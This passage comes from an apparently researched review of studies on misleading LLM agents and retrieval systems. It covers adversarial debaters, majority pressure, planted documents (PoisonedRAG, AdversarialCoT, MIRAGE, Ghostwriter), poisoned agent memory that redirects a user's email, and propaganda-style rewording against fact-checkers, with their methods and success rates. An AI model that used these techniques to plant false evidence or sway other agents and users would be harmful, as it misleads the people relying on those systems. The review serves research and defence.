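It rises to 0.39, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.52 over the next four exchanges and eventually settles at 0.55. A vote would reject the false rating after two exchanges but accept it after five. The next table shows where the honest agents end up if one thing changes.

| Change to the example | Final belief in the false rating |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
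| Honest agents keep no attachment to their original belief (γ = 0) | 1.00 |
| Honest agents are twice as stubborn (γ = 0.4) | 0.35 |
| Honest agents give the adversary a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Four honest agents instead of two, with equal attention to all | 0.40 |

In the second row, a single adversary eventually wins over all the other agents, however many there are, just by never changing its position.

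A Bayesian listener would stop updating after the adversary's first message if later messages added no new information. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, however, the adversary gains influence by repeating itself. Each honest agent also treats the other's drift toward the false rating as further support for that rating, although the drift comes from the same adversary. Schuster and colleagues similarly found that repeating a table made models more likely to treat it as correct.

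The model has no term for evidence. A forged test report could raise the weight that the honest agents give the adversary, or make them less attached to their original belief, but a genuine report would have the same effect in the formula.

### Does the model fit, and where does the adversary sit?

Abedini and colleagues compared the formula with real debates between language models. They used 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about choosing a software tool, and had each agent report a probability for every option over ten rounds. The formula accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the reported beliefs when fitted to the whole debate, depending on the model and the questions. When fitted to only the first seven rounds, it accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. However, beliefs usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after the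 seventh might do almost as well.

The researchers then varied the position of an adversary in a group of six agents. In a star network, a central agent, the hub, exchanges messages with all the others, which receive messages only from the hub. In a fully connected network, every agent receives messages from every other. The attack success rate is the share of honest agents that start with the right answer and finish with a wrong one. It covers only questions that all the honest agents end up answering correctly without an adversary.

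Averaged over six models, the rate was 0.65 for an adversary at the hub of a star, 0.33 in a fully connected group, and 0.24 for an adversary at the edge of a star. The Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts this order. Agents at the edge hear only from the hub, so they get no other view if it is hostile, and an adversary at the edge has to persuade an honest hub before it can influence the rest. If one agent in a factory reads suppliers' websites and briefs all the others, it is a hub, and a seller that persuades it may not need to persuade any other agent.

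The adversary in these debates had no documents. It was given the wrong answer as its own belief and instructed to keep defending it and rebutting the other agents. The results therefore concern stubbornness and rhetoric. They varied a lot between models. With a very stubborn, very persuasive adversary and moderately stubborn honest agents, the adversary's success rate averaged 0.09 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.49 for Ministral 3 14B across the three arrangements. The rate generally fell when the group grew from four agents to eight, when the honest agents were more persuasive, or when they gave less weight to unreliable peers.

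A stubborn agent can have this influence without any hostile instructions. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated what was wrong with plants in pictures. Grok 4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times as its grounds for changing a verdict. Qwen-VL changed its verdict far more readily than the other two. The count of 324 relies on Qwen-VL's own explanations for the changes, which may not be the real causes.

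### When the adversary has allies

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler arrangement without debate. One agent reads the answers and reasons of five peers once, then gives the final answer. Zero to five of the peers are adversaries, who all defend the same wrong option. The table shows the final agent's accuracy on difficult ten-option science and mathematics questions when all six agents use the same model.

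| Adversaries among five peers | Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5% | 53.8% | 58.7% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 51.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 40.8% | 47.8% | 54.3% |
| 3 | 26.5% | 41.2% | 36.2% |
| 4 | 13.3% | 29.3% | 23.3% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 19.5% | 15.2% |

One adversary made little difference. For two of the three models, accuracy fell most when a third adversary gave the wrong side a majority. The agents appear to have been counting votes. In a follow-up test that asked for an explanation, one agent wrote that it had gone with the majority, even though the text it was given contained the right answer.

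The instructions probably encouraged this, since they told the final agent to base its answer on the other agents' responses and not to explain its reasons. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the agent following these instructions. Still, five copies of one model are not five independent sources, and an agent that treats them as independent gives an adversary a reason to run more copies.

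Having the answer in the text partly protected an agent against adversaries. Ko and colleagues used a test of social bias that asks which person in a short passage fits a description. Some passages identify the person, and others leave it open, so that the right answer is "unknown". They had o4-mini, a reasoning model, read the opinions of GPT-4o peers. On questions about race that the passage left open, o4-mini's accuracy was 98.6% with two adversaries, 66.8% with three and 27.8% with five. When the passage gave the answer, o4-mini was still right 71.7% of the time with five adversaries.

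### Better arguments and longer ones

Ko and colleagues studied what they call perceived expertise by replacing the adversaries with larger or smaller models. The final agent saw no titles or model names, so any difference came from the arguments. On exam questions from all subjects, a Qwen 2.5 7B agent scored 29.9% against three adversaries of its own size and 22.6% against three 14B adversaries.

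Three GPT-4o adversaries lowered the score only to 25.2%, although GPT-4o is the more capable model. Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments are more convincing when they come from a model in the same family as the one being persuaded. GPT-4o may also have been less likely to argue for a falsehood.

In the next experiment, a single adversary argued for three paragraphs instead of one sentence. On the bias test, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points. Qwen 2.5 14B lost about 10 points when the passage gave the answer, and almost none when it did not. An adversary with three paragraphs can also make more points and invent more facts, so the experiment does not separate the effect of length from that of content.

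The comparison closest to a test of evidence varied the adversaries' style. Three adversaries either wrote normally or were also told to present themselves as experts, to use logic with data, facts or references, or to appeal to emotion. The styles differed in length by only about five words. None of the three instructions helped the adversaries against the 7B model. Against the 14B model, the expert and logical styles lowered accuracy on exam questions in every group of subjects. All three styles also lowered accuracy by up to 7 points on bias questions that the passage didn't answer, but had no effect when the passage gave the answer.

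This fits the idea that apparent evidence matters most when the listener has nothing to check it against. But some of the normal adversaries' instructions also allowed them to rely on fake authority or fictional sources. The comparison therefore shows the effect of asking for more evidence or authority, and is little guide to how an adversary that used neither would have done.

### An adviser with invented standards

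Wiesmeier and colleagues (2026) tested invented sources directly in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*. A leader agent had to calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe, which depends on a friction factor. For slow, smooth flow, this factor is 64 divided by the Reynolds number, a measure of how turbulent the flow is. An adviser agent insisted on 25 instead of 64, which changes the answer from the correct 0.32 pascals to 0.125. Both agents ran GPT-4o mini. Although warned that the adviser might mislead it, the leader accepted the wrong answer in 43.3% of trials.

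In some variants, the adviser cited a fabricated engineering standard, a fabricated journal article or three fabricated sources. None of these variants appears in the paper's table of key significant results. This is only weak evidence that the fabricated citations had little effect, because the researchers ran only about 30 trials per variant. Another variant lowered the rate by 23 points, to 20%, and even that drop was not statistically significant, so the tests could easily have missed a citation effect of that size.

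The order of speakers had a clearer effect. With one honest and one misleading adviser, the leader never accepted the wrong answer when the honest adviser spoke first, but accepted it in 30% of trials when the misleading one did. The paper gives 46.7% for the misleading-first order in another comparison and does not explain the difference. With two misleading advisers and one honest one, the rate was 0% when the honest adviser spoke first and 26.7% when it spoke second. When a misleading adviser spoke first, calling the advisers experts or giving them names made the leader more likely to accept the wrong answer. The leader seems to start from the first speaker's answer and adjust too little.

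Two misleading advisers without an honest one were less successful than a single misleading adviser, whereas Ko and colleagues found that larger numbers of adversaries were more successful. Wiesmeier and colleagues suggest that the two advisers supported each other too obviously. The results may differ because the leader was warned about deception, which gave it reason to be suspicious when advisers agreed, while Ko's final agent had no such warning.

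The leader was also more likely to accept a wrong answer when the error was harder to spot. In a problem about a loaded beam, it accepted fewer than 10% of wrong answers based on the wrong shape of cross-section, but significantly more when the adviser used the right shape turned on its side. It accepted 50% of wrong answers to a division problem in which the error looked like ordinary rounding. A seller's agent that claims 200 °C for a valve rated to 150 °C would therefore be more persuasive if it cited a closely related valve than an absurd one.

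When GPT-4o or o3-mini played the leader, it never accepted the wrong answer, but with about 30 trials, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 12%. GPT-4o reached the correct answer only 62% of the time, so in the other 38% it rejected the wrong answer without finding the correct one.

### Do stronger models make stronger adversaries?

GPT-4o's failure as an adversary in 2024 could suggest that more capable models are worse at arguing for falsehoods, while the Qwen results suggest that they are better. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, show why such results are hard to combine. They ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on fifteen models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared the rankings. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last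 on another.

The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average over all pairs was 0.25. Most of that agreement came from the smallest models ranking near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, the average was 0.00.

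The ninth test was a modified version of the misleading debate from 2024. Each of the fifteen models played the adversary on 200 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini always played the two honest agents. Every adversary therefore faced the same listeners, which removes the uncertainty about GPT-4o's result in the original experiment.

But the scores were too unstable to rank the models with confidence. When the researchers ran part of the test twice, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.43. They had limited each message to 512 tokens (roughly 400 words), which cut some arguments short. Removing the limit made the scores more reliable but largely reshuffled the models, and the new ranking had a correlation of just 0.21 with the old one. The average for all nine tests, including the debate with the limit, was 0.235.

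Refusals explain part of the disagreement between tests. In one of the nine, based on the experiment by Ju and colleagues, a model writes a paragraph supporting a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. When it did argue for the falsehood, it persuaded the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all models. It may have agreed to defend mainly the easier claims, so the 91% could overstate how persuasive it is. Still, a low score on this kind of test can reflect a model's refusal to deceive more than an inability to do so.

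An adversary can choose a model that does not refuse the task, or train one, as Wei and colleagues did with their prosecutor. The scores of models with safeguards are therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a determined adversary could be. Resistance to persuasion is just as hard to summarise, because o3-mini rejected a single misleading adviser every time, while the similar o4-mini often yielded to a majority.

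The persuader has no documents to search in any of the nine tests, so the tests cannot show whether a stronger model would gain more from retrieval than GPT-4o did in 2024, when the web text gained it some agreement but almost no votes.

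## Evidence planted where agents search

In a debate, the adversary delivers its argument to the agents it wants to persuade, but planted evidence works only if the target's search retrieves it and the target believes it. An adversary that puts a forged test report on a website has to wait for the purchasing agent to search for the K-20 valve, and it cannot control what else the search returns. The forgery fails if the search software ranks other pages above it, or if the agent reads it but trusts the manufacturer's datasheet instead.

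For a single planted document, the two combine by multiplication:

attack success rate = share of questions for which the search retrieves the document × share of those questions on which the target then gives the adversary's answer

If the search retrieves a planted document for 90% of questions and the document convinces the target half the time, the attack succeeds on 45% of questions. Some studies report this combined rate. Others report only how often a retrieved document convinced the target, which gives a higher number. A few skip the search and put the document directly into the target's input.

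### Five false texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* set out these two requirements in 2024 as the *retrieval condition* and the *generation condition*. For each question, such as who runs OpenAI, the adversary picks a wrong answer, such as Tim Cook. GPT-4 writes a passage of about 30 words supporting that answer, and the adversary puts the question in front of it. The search software ranks texts by how close their meaning is to the question, so a text that opens with the question ranks very high. The passage does not have to cite anything; in the published example, it just states that Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI.

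The researchers planted five such texts per question in databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Google's PaLM 2 gave the planted answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in three sets of 100.

Five planted texts among millions could fill most of what the model read because the system passed it only five texts for each question. On the first set, planted texts took 96% of those places. The result shows that this kind of search is easy to fool and that a model will repeat what all its sources state. It gives little evidence about whether a model would follow a planted text when it also read honest ones.

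Incomplete versions of the attack are more informative. The table shows results for the first question set.

| Planted text | Share of the five places it took | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage only | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The question alone filled every place among the retrieved texts but almost never produced the false answer. The false passage alone filled fewer than half of the places but produced the false answer on 69% of the questions, so it must sometimes have worked even when honest texts were retrieved with it.

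The instruction took fewer places than the full attack, which makes the two hard to compare. But on the second question set, the instruction and the false passage each took 99% of the places. The instruction succeeded on 93% of the questions and the false passage on 100%, so giving the model an order had no advantage over giving it false information.

### One planted document among five

In *AdversarialCoT*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) allowed the adversary to plant only one document per question. The search passed five documents to the model, so the planted one appeared alongside four others. The main targets were reasoning models, and the adversary could read the reasoning they wrote before answering.

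The adversary used another model to write a document in the same form. The document opens with a plan to go through the sources, discusses each in turn and ends with the wrong answer. If the search failed to retrieve it, the adversary made it more relevant to the question. If the target read it and rejected it, the adversary looked up which evidence the target had relied on and added a rebuttal. After up to three revisions, the attack succeeded on 52% to 80% of questions, depending on the model and the question set.

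Another test used two small models, one standard and one trained to reason, and measured retrieval separately from belief. The last two columns show how often the target gave the false answer once it had the document.

| Planted document | Retrieved | Believed by the standard model | Believed by the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence false claim | 99% | 32% | 24% |
| Instruction to give the false answer | 99% | 34% | 25% |
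| Instruction that also dismisses the other documents | 95% | 68% | 34% |
| False passage in the style of *PoisonedRAG* | 99% | 59% | 52% |
| Imitated reasoning, first draft | 74% | 72% | 76% |
| Imitated reasoning, revised | 91% | 79% | 81% |

An adversary that knew the question could easily get its text retrieved, but had more trouble getting the model to believe it. The more forceful instruction was half as effective on the reasoning model as on the other model, while the false passage was only slightly less effective and the imitated reasoning was no less effective. Writing out its reasoning may therefore protect a model better against instructions than against arguments, although this result comes from one pair of models and 100 questions.

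The adversary revised only the imitated reasoning and stopped once an attempt worked, so the first draft is the fairer comparison with the false passage. The draft was more convincing than the passage, but the search failed to retrieve it a quarter of the time. Their overall success rates were similar. The draft succeeded on 53% of questions with the standard model and 56% with the reasoning model, compared with 58% and 51% for the passage.

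It is also unclear how much of the imitation's effect came from its style and how much from its reasons. A document that works through the sources sounds like the target but also gives reasons, and the revised version argues against the specific evidence the target relied on. Song and colleagues did not test the same reasons in ordinary prose. Style probably had some effect, because a document written for one model usually worked less well on another.

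### Revising a document until it persuades

The adversary in *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) has a harder task because it knows neither the users' questions nor the target's search software and model. It takes a genuine document, such as a biomedical paper, and changes a fact in it. A model then makes up questions that six kinds of reader might ask, from a novice to an expert, and works some of them into the text so that a search will match it.

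The last step is meant to make the false document more persuasive. A model standing in for the target reads it alongside the genuine version and answers a question, and a judge model records whether the stand-in gave the false answer. Another model then edits the false document based on the judge's explanation. This repeats for up to 20 rounds.

GPT-4o mini then answered each question using five retrieved documents. The search retrieved the false document for 75.7% of questions about biomedicine, 99.7% of those about company finances and all of those about news events. When the search retrieved the false document, the model gave the false answer in 78.3%, 95.8% and 74.8% of cases, respectively. Including the questions for which the search missed the document, the biomedical attack succeeded on about 59% of questions.

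Chen and colleagues also ran the biomedical attack without the persuasion step. The search retrieved the document more often, for 80.3% of questions, but the model believed it in only 61.4% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 49%. Persuasion added between 4 and 10 percentage points to the overall rate. The exact gain is uncertain because the paper gives the final belief rate as 78.3% in one table and 70.5% in another, where it seems to have swapped two measures. The revisions kept whatever worked on the stand-in, so the gain could come from invented evidence, clearer wording or both.

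Giving the model more legitimate documents did not protect it. When the search returned 20 documents instead of five, the false one misled the model less often, in 62.8% of the cases where it was retrieved, but the search retrieved it for 95.1% of questions. The attack still succeeded for about 60% of questions.

The attack was much weaker when the adversary had to prepare one document for questions about any fact in the original. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of 16% to 19%. The attack is easier for an adversary that cares about only one fact, such as the temperature limit of a valve.

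### Invented statistics with instructions attached

Yang and colleagues mostly skipped the search and put their text directly into the model's input, so their results show only whether a model believes the text once it has it. In their attack, Ghostwriter, a small model rewrites a bare claim with invented statistics, case studies and the phrasing of a research report. In one example, the claim was that women are too timid to lead. When a user asked for help choosing between a man and a woman for a senior job, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cited an invented survey of 5,000 executives and favoured the man.

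The main test used 729 claims, 301 of them stereotypes and the rest mostly falsehoods about brands, medicine and politics. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 (contradicts the claim) to 10 (fully supports it). When GPT-4o mini wrote the evidence, the attack raised the average score of GPT-4o's answers from 1.9 to 7.5 and of DeepSeek-V3's from 2.2 to 7.9. A version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained for the task wrote more effective evidence. On direct questions about medical falsehoods, GPT-4o's answers scored 2.6 without an attack, 7.6 with GPT-4o mini's evidence and 9.0 with Qwen's.

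Newer models did only somewhat better. The next table covers 33 claims.

| Model | Average score, GPT-4o mini's evidence | Average score, Qwen's evidence | Answers scoring at least 8, Qwen's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.5 | 9.6 | 32 of 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.9 | 9.3 | 30 of 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 28 of 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 27 of 33 |

Yang and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models as guarded by classifiers, programs that screen the input before the model answers. A blocked input scored 1. Nearly all the resistance came from these blocks, and when the text got through, the model supported the claim. The sample is too small to rank GPT-5.4 against Claude Opus 4.7.

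These scores do not measure the effect of the evidence alone, because the injected text also contains instructions to open with the claim whenever the user's question is related to it, argue for the claim and avoid contradicting it. A high score may therefore reflect the model following these instructions more than being persuaded by the evidence. The judge's criteria also reward concrete evidence, so an answer can score well on them by just repeating the invented statistics.

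Yang and colleagues removed each part of the attack in turn. Without the invented evidence, the instructions produced lower scores, especially on sensitive subjects, where the models refused to support the bare claim. Without the instructions, the evidence also had less effect, because the models treated it as something to quote rather than a view to adopt. The paper plots these results as distributions without stating the averages, so it gives no figure for how far the evidence alone moves a model, which is the most important number for retrieval-augmented persuasion.

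Another test kept the instructions and changed the evidence. The scores are averages over GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

| Injected text, with the same instructions | Medical falsehoods | Falsehoods about brands |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Short supporting sentence | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Evidence written by GPT-4o mini | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Evidence written by Qwen | 9.0 | 9.5 |

The elaborate evidence made a large difference on medical claims, which the models tended not to support, but on brands a short sentence worked almost as well. This is fairly good evidence that invented research helps get a model to support claims it otherwise tends not to, though the longer texts differ from the short sentence in more than their statistics.

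Yang and colleagues conclude that the planted evidence, not the injected instructions, gets past the models' safeguards. This test cannot show that, because every attack in it included the instructions. Their results without the instructions suggest otherwise.

### True answers to neighbouring questions

Zhang and colleagues planted documents that truthfully answered slightly altered questions. The documents had no instructions attached, but they still lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on average and by 17.3 at most.

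Zhang and colleagues also measured *answer adoption*, the share of runs in which an agent asked the original question gave the answer to the altered one. They needed this measure because accuracy could also fall if the planted documents confused the agent into giving some other wrong answer. Adoption occurred in all 12 model-benchmark pairings. Accuracy fell most for Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on the XBench benchmark, where the overall adoption rate was 27%. The rate was 20.7% among questions the agent had answered correctly without the planted documents and 41.3% among those it had got wrong.

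Agents can thus adopt the neighbouring answer often without losing much accuracy. On another benchmark, Tongyi adopted it in 36.3% of runs, but its accuracy fell by only 7.7 points, from 27.0% to 19.3%, because it was often replacing one wrong answer with another. Some of the neighbouring answers are also natural mistakes that an agent might make without planted evidence, and the main results do not show how often the agents gave them before the researchers planted anything.

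An agent that browses also has to choose which pages to open, because search results show only a short extract of each. On 100 XBench questions, extracts from planted documents appeared in every run for both Tongyi and Gemini 3 Flash. Tongyi opened at least one planted document in 74 runs, and Gemini did so in 2.

The two agents were about equally accurate without planted documents, at 69.3% and 74.3%. Planted documents lowered Tongyi's accuracy by 17.3 points and Gemini's by 3.3. Gemini may have been more robust because it opened fewer pages, but the agents differ in other ways. Gemini still adopted the neighbouring answer in 7.7% of runs. It hardly ever opened a planted page, so the extract alone may sometimes have misled it.

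Zhang and colleagues report that the position and format of the evidence also matter. Tongyi adopted the planted answer on 9% of questions when the document appeared early in its search, 10% when it appeared midway and 15% when it appeared late. Adoption was 23% when the document was a record with a labelled answer and 19% when it was ordinary prose. Each condition covered only 100 questions, so the six-question gap between early and late and the four-question gap between formats could each be due to chance. The pattern is plausible, since a late document is more recent when the agent writes its answer and a labelled answer is easier to copy.

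These experiments do not show how easily such pages would rank well in a real web search. Zhang and colleagues did not publish their documents on the web, to avoid contaminating future tests. For three of the benchmarks, they mixed the documents with Google's results and re-ranked the combined list by similarity to the query. This ignores a site's reputation and age, which might keep a new page from an unknown seller far down the list in a real search.

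### Copies in more than one place

*PoisonedRAG* planted five texts that all made the same claim. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested whether spreading copies of planted texts across databases helps the adversary. They ran 432 combinations of settings, including question set, search method and language model. The system searched either one poisoned database or two databases holding the same collection, with planted texts in one or both.

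Adding a clean second database lowered the attack success rate by 4.4 percentage points on average. Planting false texts in that database too raised the rate by 6.2 points from this lower level, which implies that attacks succeeded only about 2 points more often with two poisoned databases than with one. The adversary therefore benefited mainly from removing a clean source. The remaining gain was presumably small because the second database also brought another copy of the honest documents.

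The clean copy added no new information, so it may have helped by taking places in the search results. Pereira and colleagues' averages combine retrieval and belief, so they do not show whether the models also gave repeated text extra weight, as the models Schuster and colleagues tested did.

Other settings had larger effects. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was 16.9 points more susceptible than Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and a search method that follows links between related documents lowered the success rate by 14.3 points compared with keyword search.

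Repetition also mattered when the planted documents were true. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, Tongyi was right 49.5% of the time when ten planted records all answered the same neighbouring question, and 73.0% when they answered several different ones. The 73.0% is higher than Tongyi's accuracy on any of the four benchmarks without planted documents, perhaps because several neighbouring facts worked as clues or because these questions were easier than most.

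### Ten documents for a whole subject

The attacks so far target one question or one document. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to shift a system's stance on a whole subject with ten planted documents. Some systems give neutral answers when a user asks directly about a sensitive topic, so the adversary targets related questions instead. For example, an adversary who wants to change opinions about whether there is an AI bubble might target questions about Microsoft's shares and the dot-com crash.

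The attack covers 40 topics in politics, sport, entertainment and society, with an average of 146 related questions per topic. An AI agent maps which questions lead to similar search results or are relevant to one another. It writes a document for one cluster of questions, tests it on a stand-in model and extends it to neighbouring clusters as long as it keeps working. A final edit makes the document easier to find.

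The main result is the share of related questions on which the answer moved towards the adversary's view. The ranges below cover attempts to promote or discredit a topic, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the answers.

| Search software | Questions with a planted document retrieved | Answers that moved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| BGE | 39–44% | 27–33% |
| DPR | 21–23% | 14–17% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 13–16% | 12–14% |

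With Qwen3-Embedding, the strongest search software, the attack had less than half the effect it had with BGE, and even that figure of 12–14% is probably too high. When Gong and colleagues tried the method from *PoisonedRAG* against Qwen3-Embedding, the search retrieved planted documents for only about 1% of questions, but nearly 5% of answers appeared to move as intended. Most of those changes must be noise. If the same noise affects the main attack, its real effect with Qwen3-Embedding was about 8 or 9 points.

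Manipulating a system's answers can also change its users' opinions. In a study of 81 students, 27 asked a manipulated system about Joe Biden and LeBron James, and 14 of them moved towards the intended view. Opinions stayed largely stable among those who used a clean system. A third group tried to spot the manipulation, but only 22% identified Biden as its subject and 7% identified James. The groups were small, and the study covered only two people, both famous, about whom most students presumably already had opinions.

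### Evidence the agent saves for later

An agent with long-term memory can retrieve planted evidence from its own notes. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) studies personal assistants that read a user's email and calendar and save what they learn. In the paper's main example, an adversary sends an email saying that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it retrieves the address and sends the message to the adversary.

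This attack is also called GhostWriter but is unrelated to the one by Yang and colleagues. It requires an extra step, because the agent must save the information before it can retrieve it. The adversary cannot see or edit the memory and does not know exactly what the user will ask, but it can word the email to resemble common requests so that the agent is more likely to retrieve the note when the user makes one.

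Torres and colleagues tested 16 scenarios on five agent designs, each with four language models. On average, the agents saved the false content in about 98% of cases, because most are built to keep nearly everything. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they then retrieved it about 94% of the time. The average *activation rate*, or how often the saved content changed what the agent did, was about 60% across all the models. Only two designs sometimes failed to save the false content. Both rewrite incoming material before storing it, and they also tended to retrieve the false content less often.

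The main results use "descriptive" messages, which state a false fact or make a polite request, instead of "directive" ones, which give orders. The changed address is a clear example of fabricated evidence, because the email only reports a false fact and the agent draws the conclusion. But a polite request is still an instruction, so the 60% figure reflects both persuasion and a mild form of prompt injection.

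Memory also makes it harder for an agent to judge where its evidence came from. Suppose the valve seller emails the purchasing agent in March, saying that a new seal has raised the K-20's limit to 200 °C. If the agent stores only extracted facts, it might record the new limit without the sender's name. When an engineer asks about the valve in June, the agent finds the figure in its own notes, with nothing to show that it came from the seller.

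## Attacks on automated fact-checkers

An automated fact-checker searches for evidence about a claim and judges whether the claim is true. A factory could use one to check the claim that the K-20 is rated for 200 °C before its purchasing agent relies on it. Adversaries can mislead a fact-checker by rewording the claim or by adding false evidence. Researchers have tried both, which makes fact-checkers useful for comparing the effects of rhetoric and evidence.

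### From claim to verdict

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba et al., 2025) describes four stages of automated fact-checking: picking out a claim worth checking, retrieving evidence, giving a verdict and, in some cases, writing a justification. The verdict is usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", though some experiments allow only "true" and "false".

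A simple checker searches for the claim itself, while newer ones use LLM agents to split the claim into smaller questions. For the valve, an agent might ask who published the 200 °C figure, which seal the K-20 uses and at what temperature that seal softens. It searches for each answer separately and combines them. A planted page about the rating may therefore fail to mislead the agent because a genuine page about the seal contradicts it.

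### Fifteen ways to reword a claim

*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, published in January 2026, tests rewording alone. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B rewrite claims using techniques common in propaganda, such as slogans, appeals to patriotism and vague language. The model had to write a single sentence of similar length and add no facts. The claims came from two benchmarks based on Wikipedia, FEVER and FEVEROUS. Claims in FEVEROUS are longer and come with more evidence, including tables.

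Rewording can accidentally make a false claim true or impossible to check, so an annotator checked 30 examples of each of 23 techniques against the evidence. The researchers dropped eight techniques that preserved the original verdict in 80% of examples or fewer, which left 15 in five groups.

The researchers tested verdicts and retrieval separately. In the main test of verdicts, they gave the checker the correct evidence, so missing evidence could not cause a wrong verdict. Most of the detailed results are for RoBERTa, a small language model they trained on each benchmark. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, lost about as much accuracy.

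When RoBERTa had the correct evidence, a randomly chosen technique lowered its accuracy from 94.3% to 76.4% on FEVER and from 89.4% to 72.6% on FEVEROUS. Simpler edits, such as typos and synonyms, never lowered it below 84%.

However, most of the new mistakes would not help someone spread a falsehood. After rewording, RoBERTa accepted only 7.0% of the false claims it had originally caught on FEVER and 3.9% on FEVEROUS, but it rejected 39.2% and 44.9%, respectively, of the true claims it had originally accepted. The checker could answer only "true" or "false", so "not enough information" may have been a reasonable verdict for some of the true claims it rejected.

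Correct evidence protected the checker considerably. When RoBERTa saw only the claim, it accepted about 31% of the reworded falsehoods on each benchmark. But even when the checker had the correct evidence, an adversary who could try all 15 versions of a false claim and keep the best one succeeded with 75.9% of false claims on FEVER and 43.4% on FEVEROUS.

The next table shows how often individual techniques got false claims accepted despite correct evidence. It also shows how much *recall* fell when a keyword search used the reworded claim. Recall is the share of the correct pages that appear in the top five results. Each cell gives the FEVER figure first and the FEVEROUS figure second.

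| Technique | False claims accepted | Recall lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation (vague wording) | 38% / 15% | 53 / 56 |
| Repetition | 25% / 10% | 9 / 3 |
| Slogan | 7% / 18% | 29 / 29 |
| Appeal to patriotism or group pride | 10% / 6% | 16 / 12 |
| Appeal to authority | 7% / 4% | 8 / 7 |
| Emotionally loaded language | 4% / 3% | 14 / 4 |
| Casting doubt on someone | 1% / 3% | 12 / 10 |

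Obfuscation did the most damage because it removes details needed both to find evidence and to check the claim against it. One false claim was that the Malaysian plover's eggs take 50 days to hatch, when according to the evidence they take about 30. The reworded version gave the time as roughly a month and a half and called the bird only "the species". The vaguer time makes the contradiction harder to spot, and leaving out the bird's name makes the evidence harder to find. Software that searches by meaning instead of keywords performed better on average, but obfuscation still reduced its recall by 42 points on FEVER and 45 on FEVEROUS.

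Leite and colleagues call manipulative wording the most damaging group, but the effects of its three techniques, loaded language, repetition and obfuscation, differed. Loaded language had little effect on verdicts. Repetition fooled the checker fairly often by drawing attention away from the false part of the claim, but it hardly affected retrieval because it keeps the original words. The loss of detail therefore explains only the effect of obfuscation.

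Length does not explain the results either. Obfuscated claims were almost exactly as long as the originals, and several of the techniques that added the most words had little effect when the checker had the evidence. The weak effect of appeals to authority is less informative about fabricated citations, because the rewriting model could not add names or facts.

### When the lie gets lost in the rewording

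Nobody could check the plover sentence without knowing which species it meant. It may still be false, but it no longer makes the original false claim. The annotation required only the verdict to stay the same, not the meaning.

In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that an attack's measured success can depend heavily on whether rewordings that remove the original falsehood are counted. They had two models reword 400 false claims from FEVER in five ways and counted how often a checker stopped rejecting them. They then counted only the cases that kept the original falsehood. In the worst case, the success rate fell from 78.4% to 0.27%, or from 294 of 375 claims to one. For example, one model took the false claim that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010 and changed the year to 2007, which is correct. The usual measure counted the checker's new verdict as a successful attack.

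The correction lowered GPT-4.1's success rate against an older checker only from 57.1% to 51.7% when the model turned claims into more complex statements. The corrected figures are also approximate, because Cen and colleagues used an automatic test of meaning that agreed with human reviewers on 87.5% of a sample.

The 15 techniques were not retested. Leite's annotator checked 30 obfuscated claims and found that 28 kept their original verdict, so the 38% success rate on FEVER is probably not due entirely to claims that stopped being false. But the sample is small, and a stricter test of meaning would presumably reject more of the claims.

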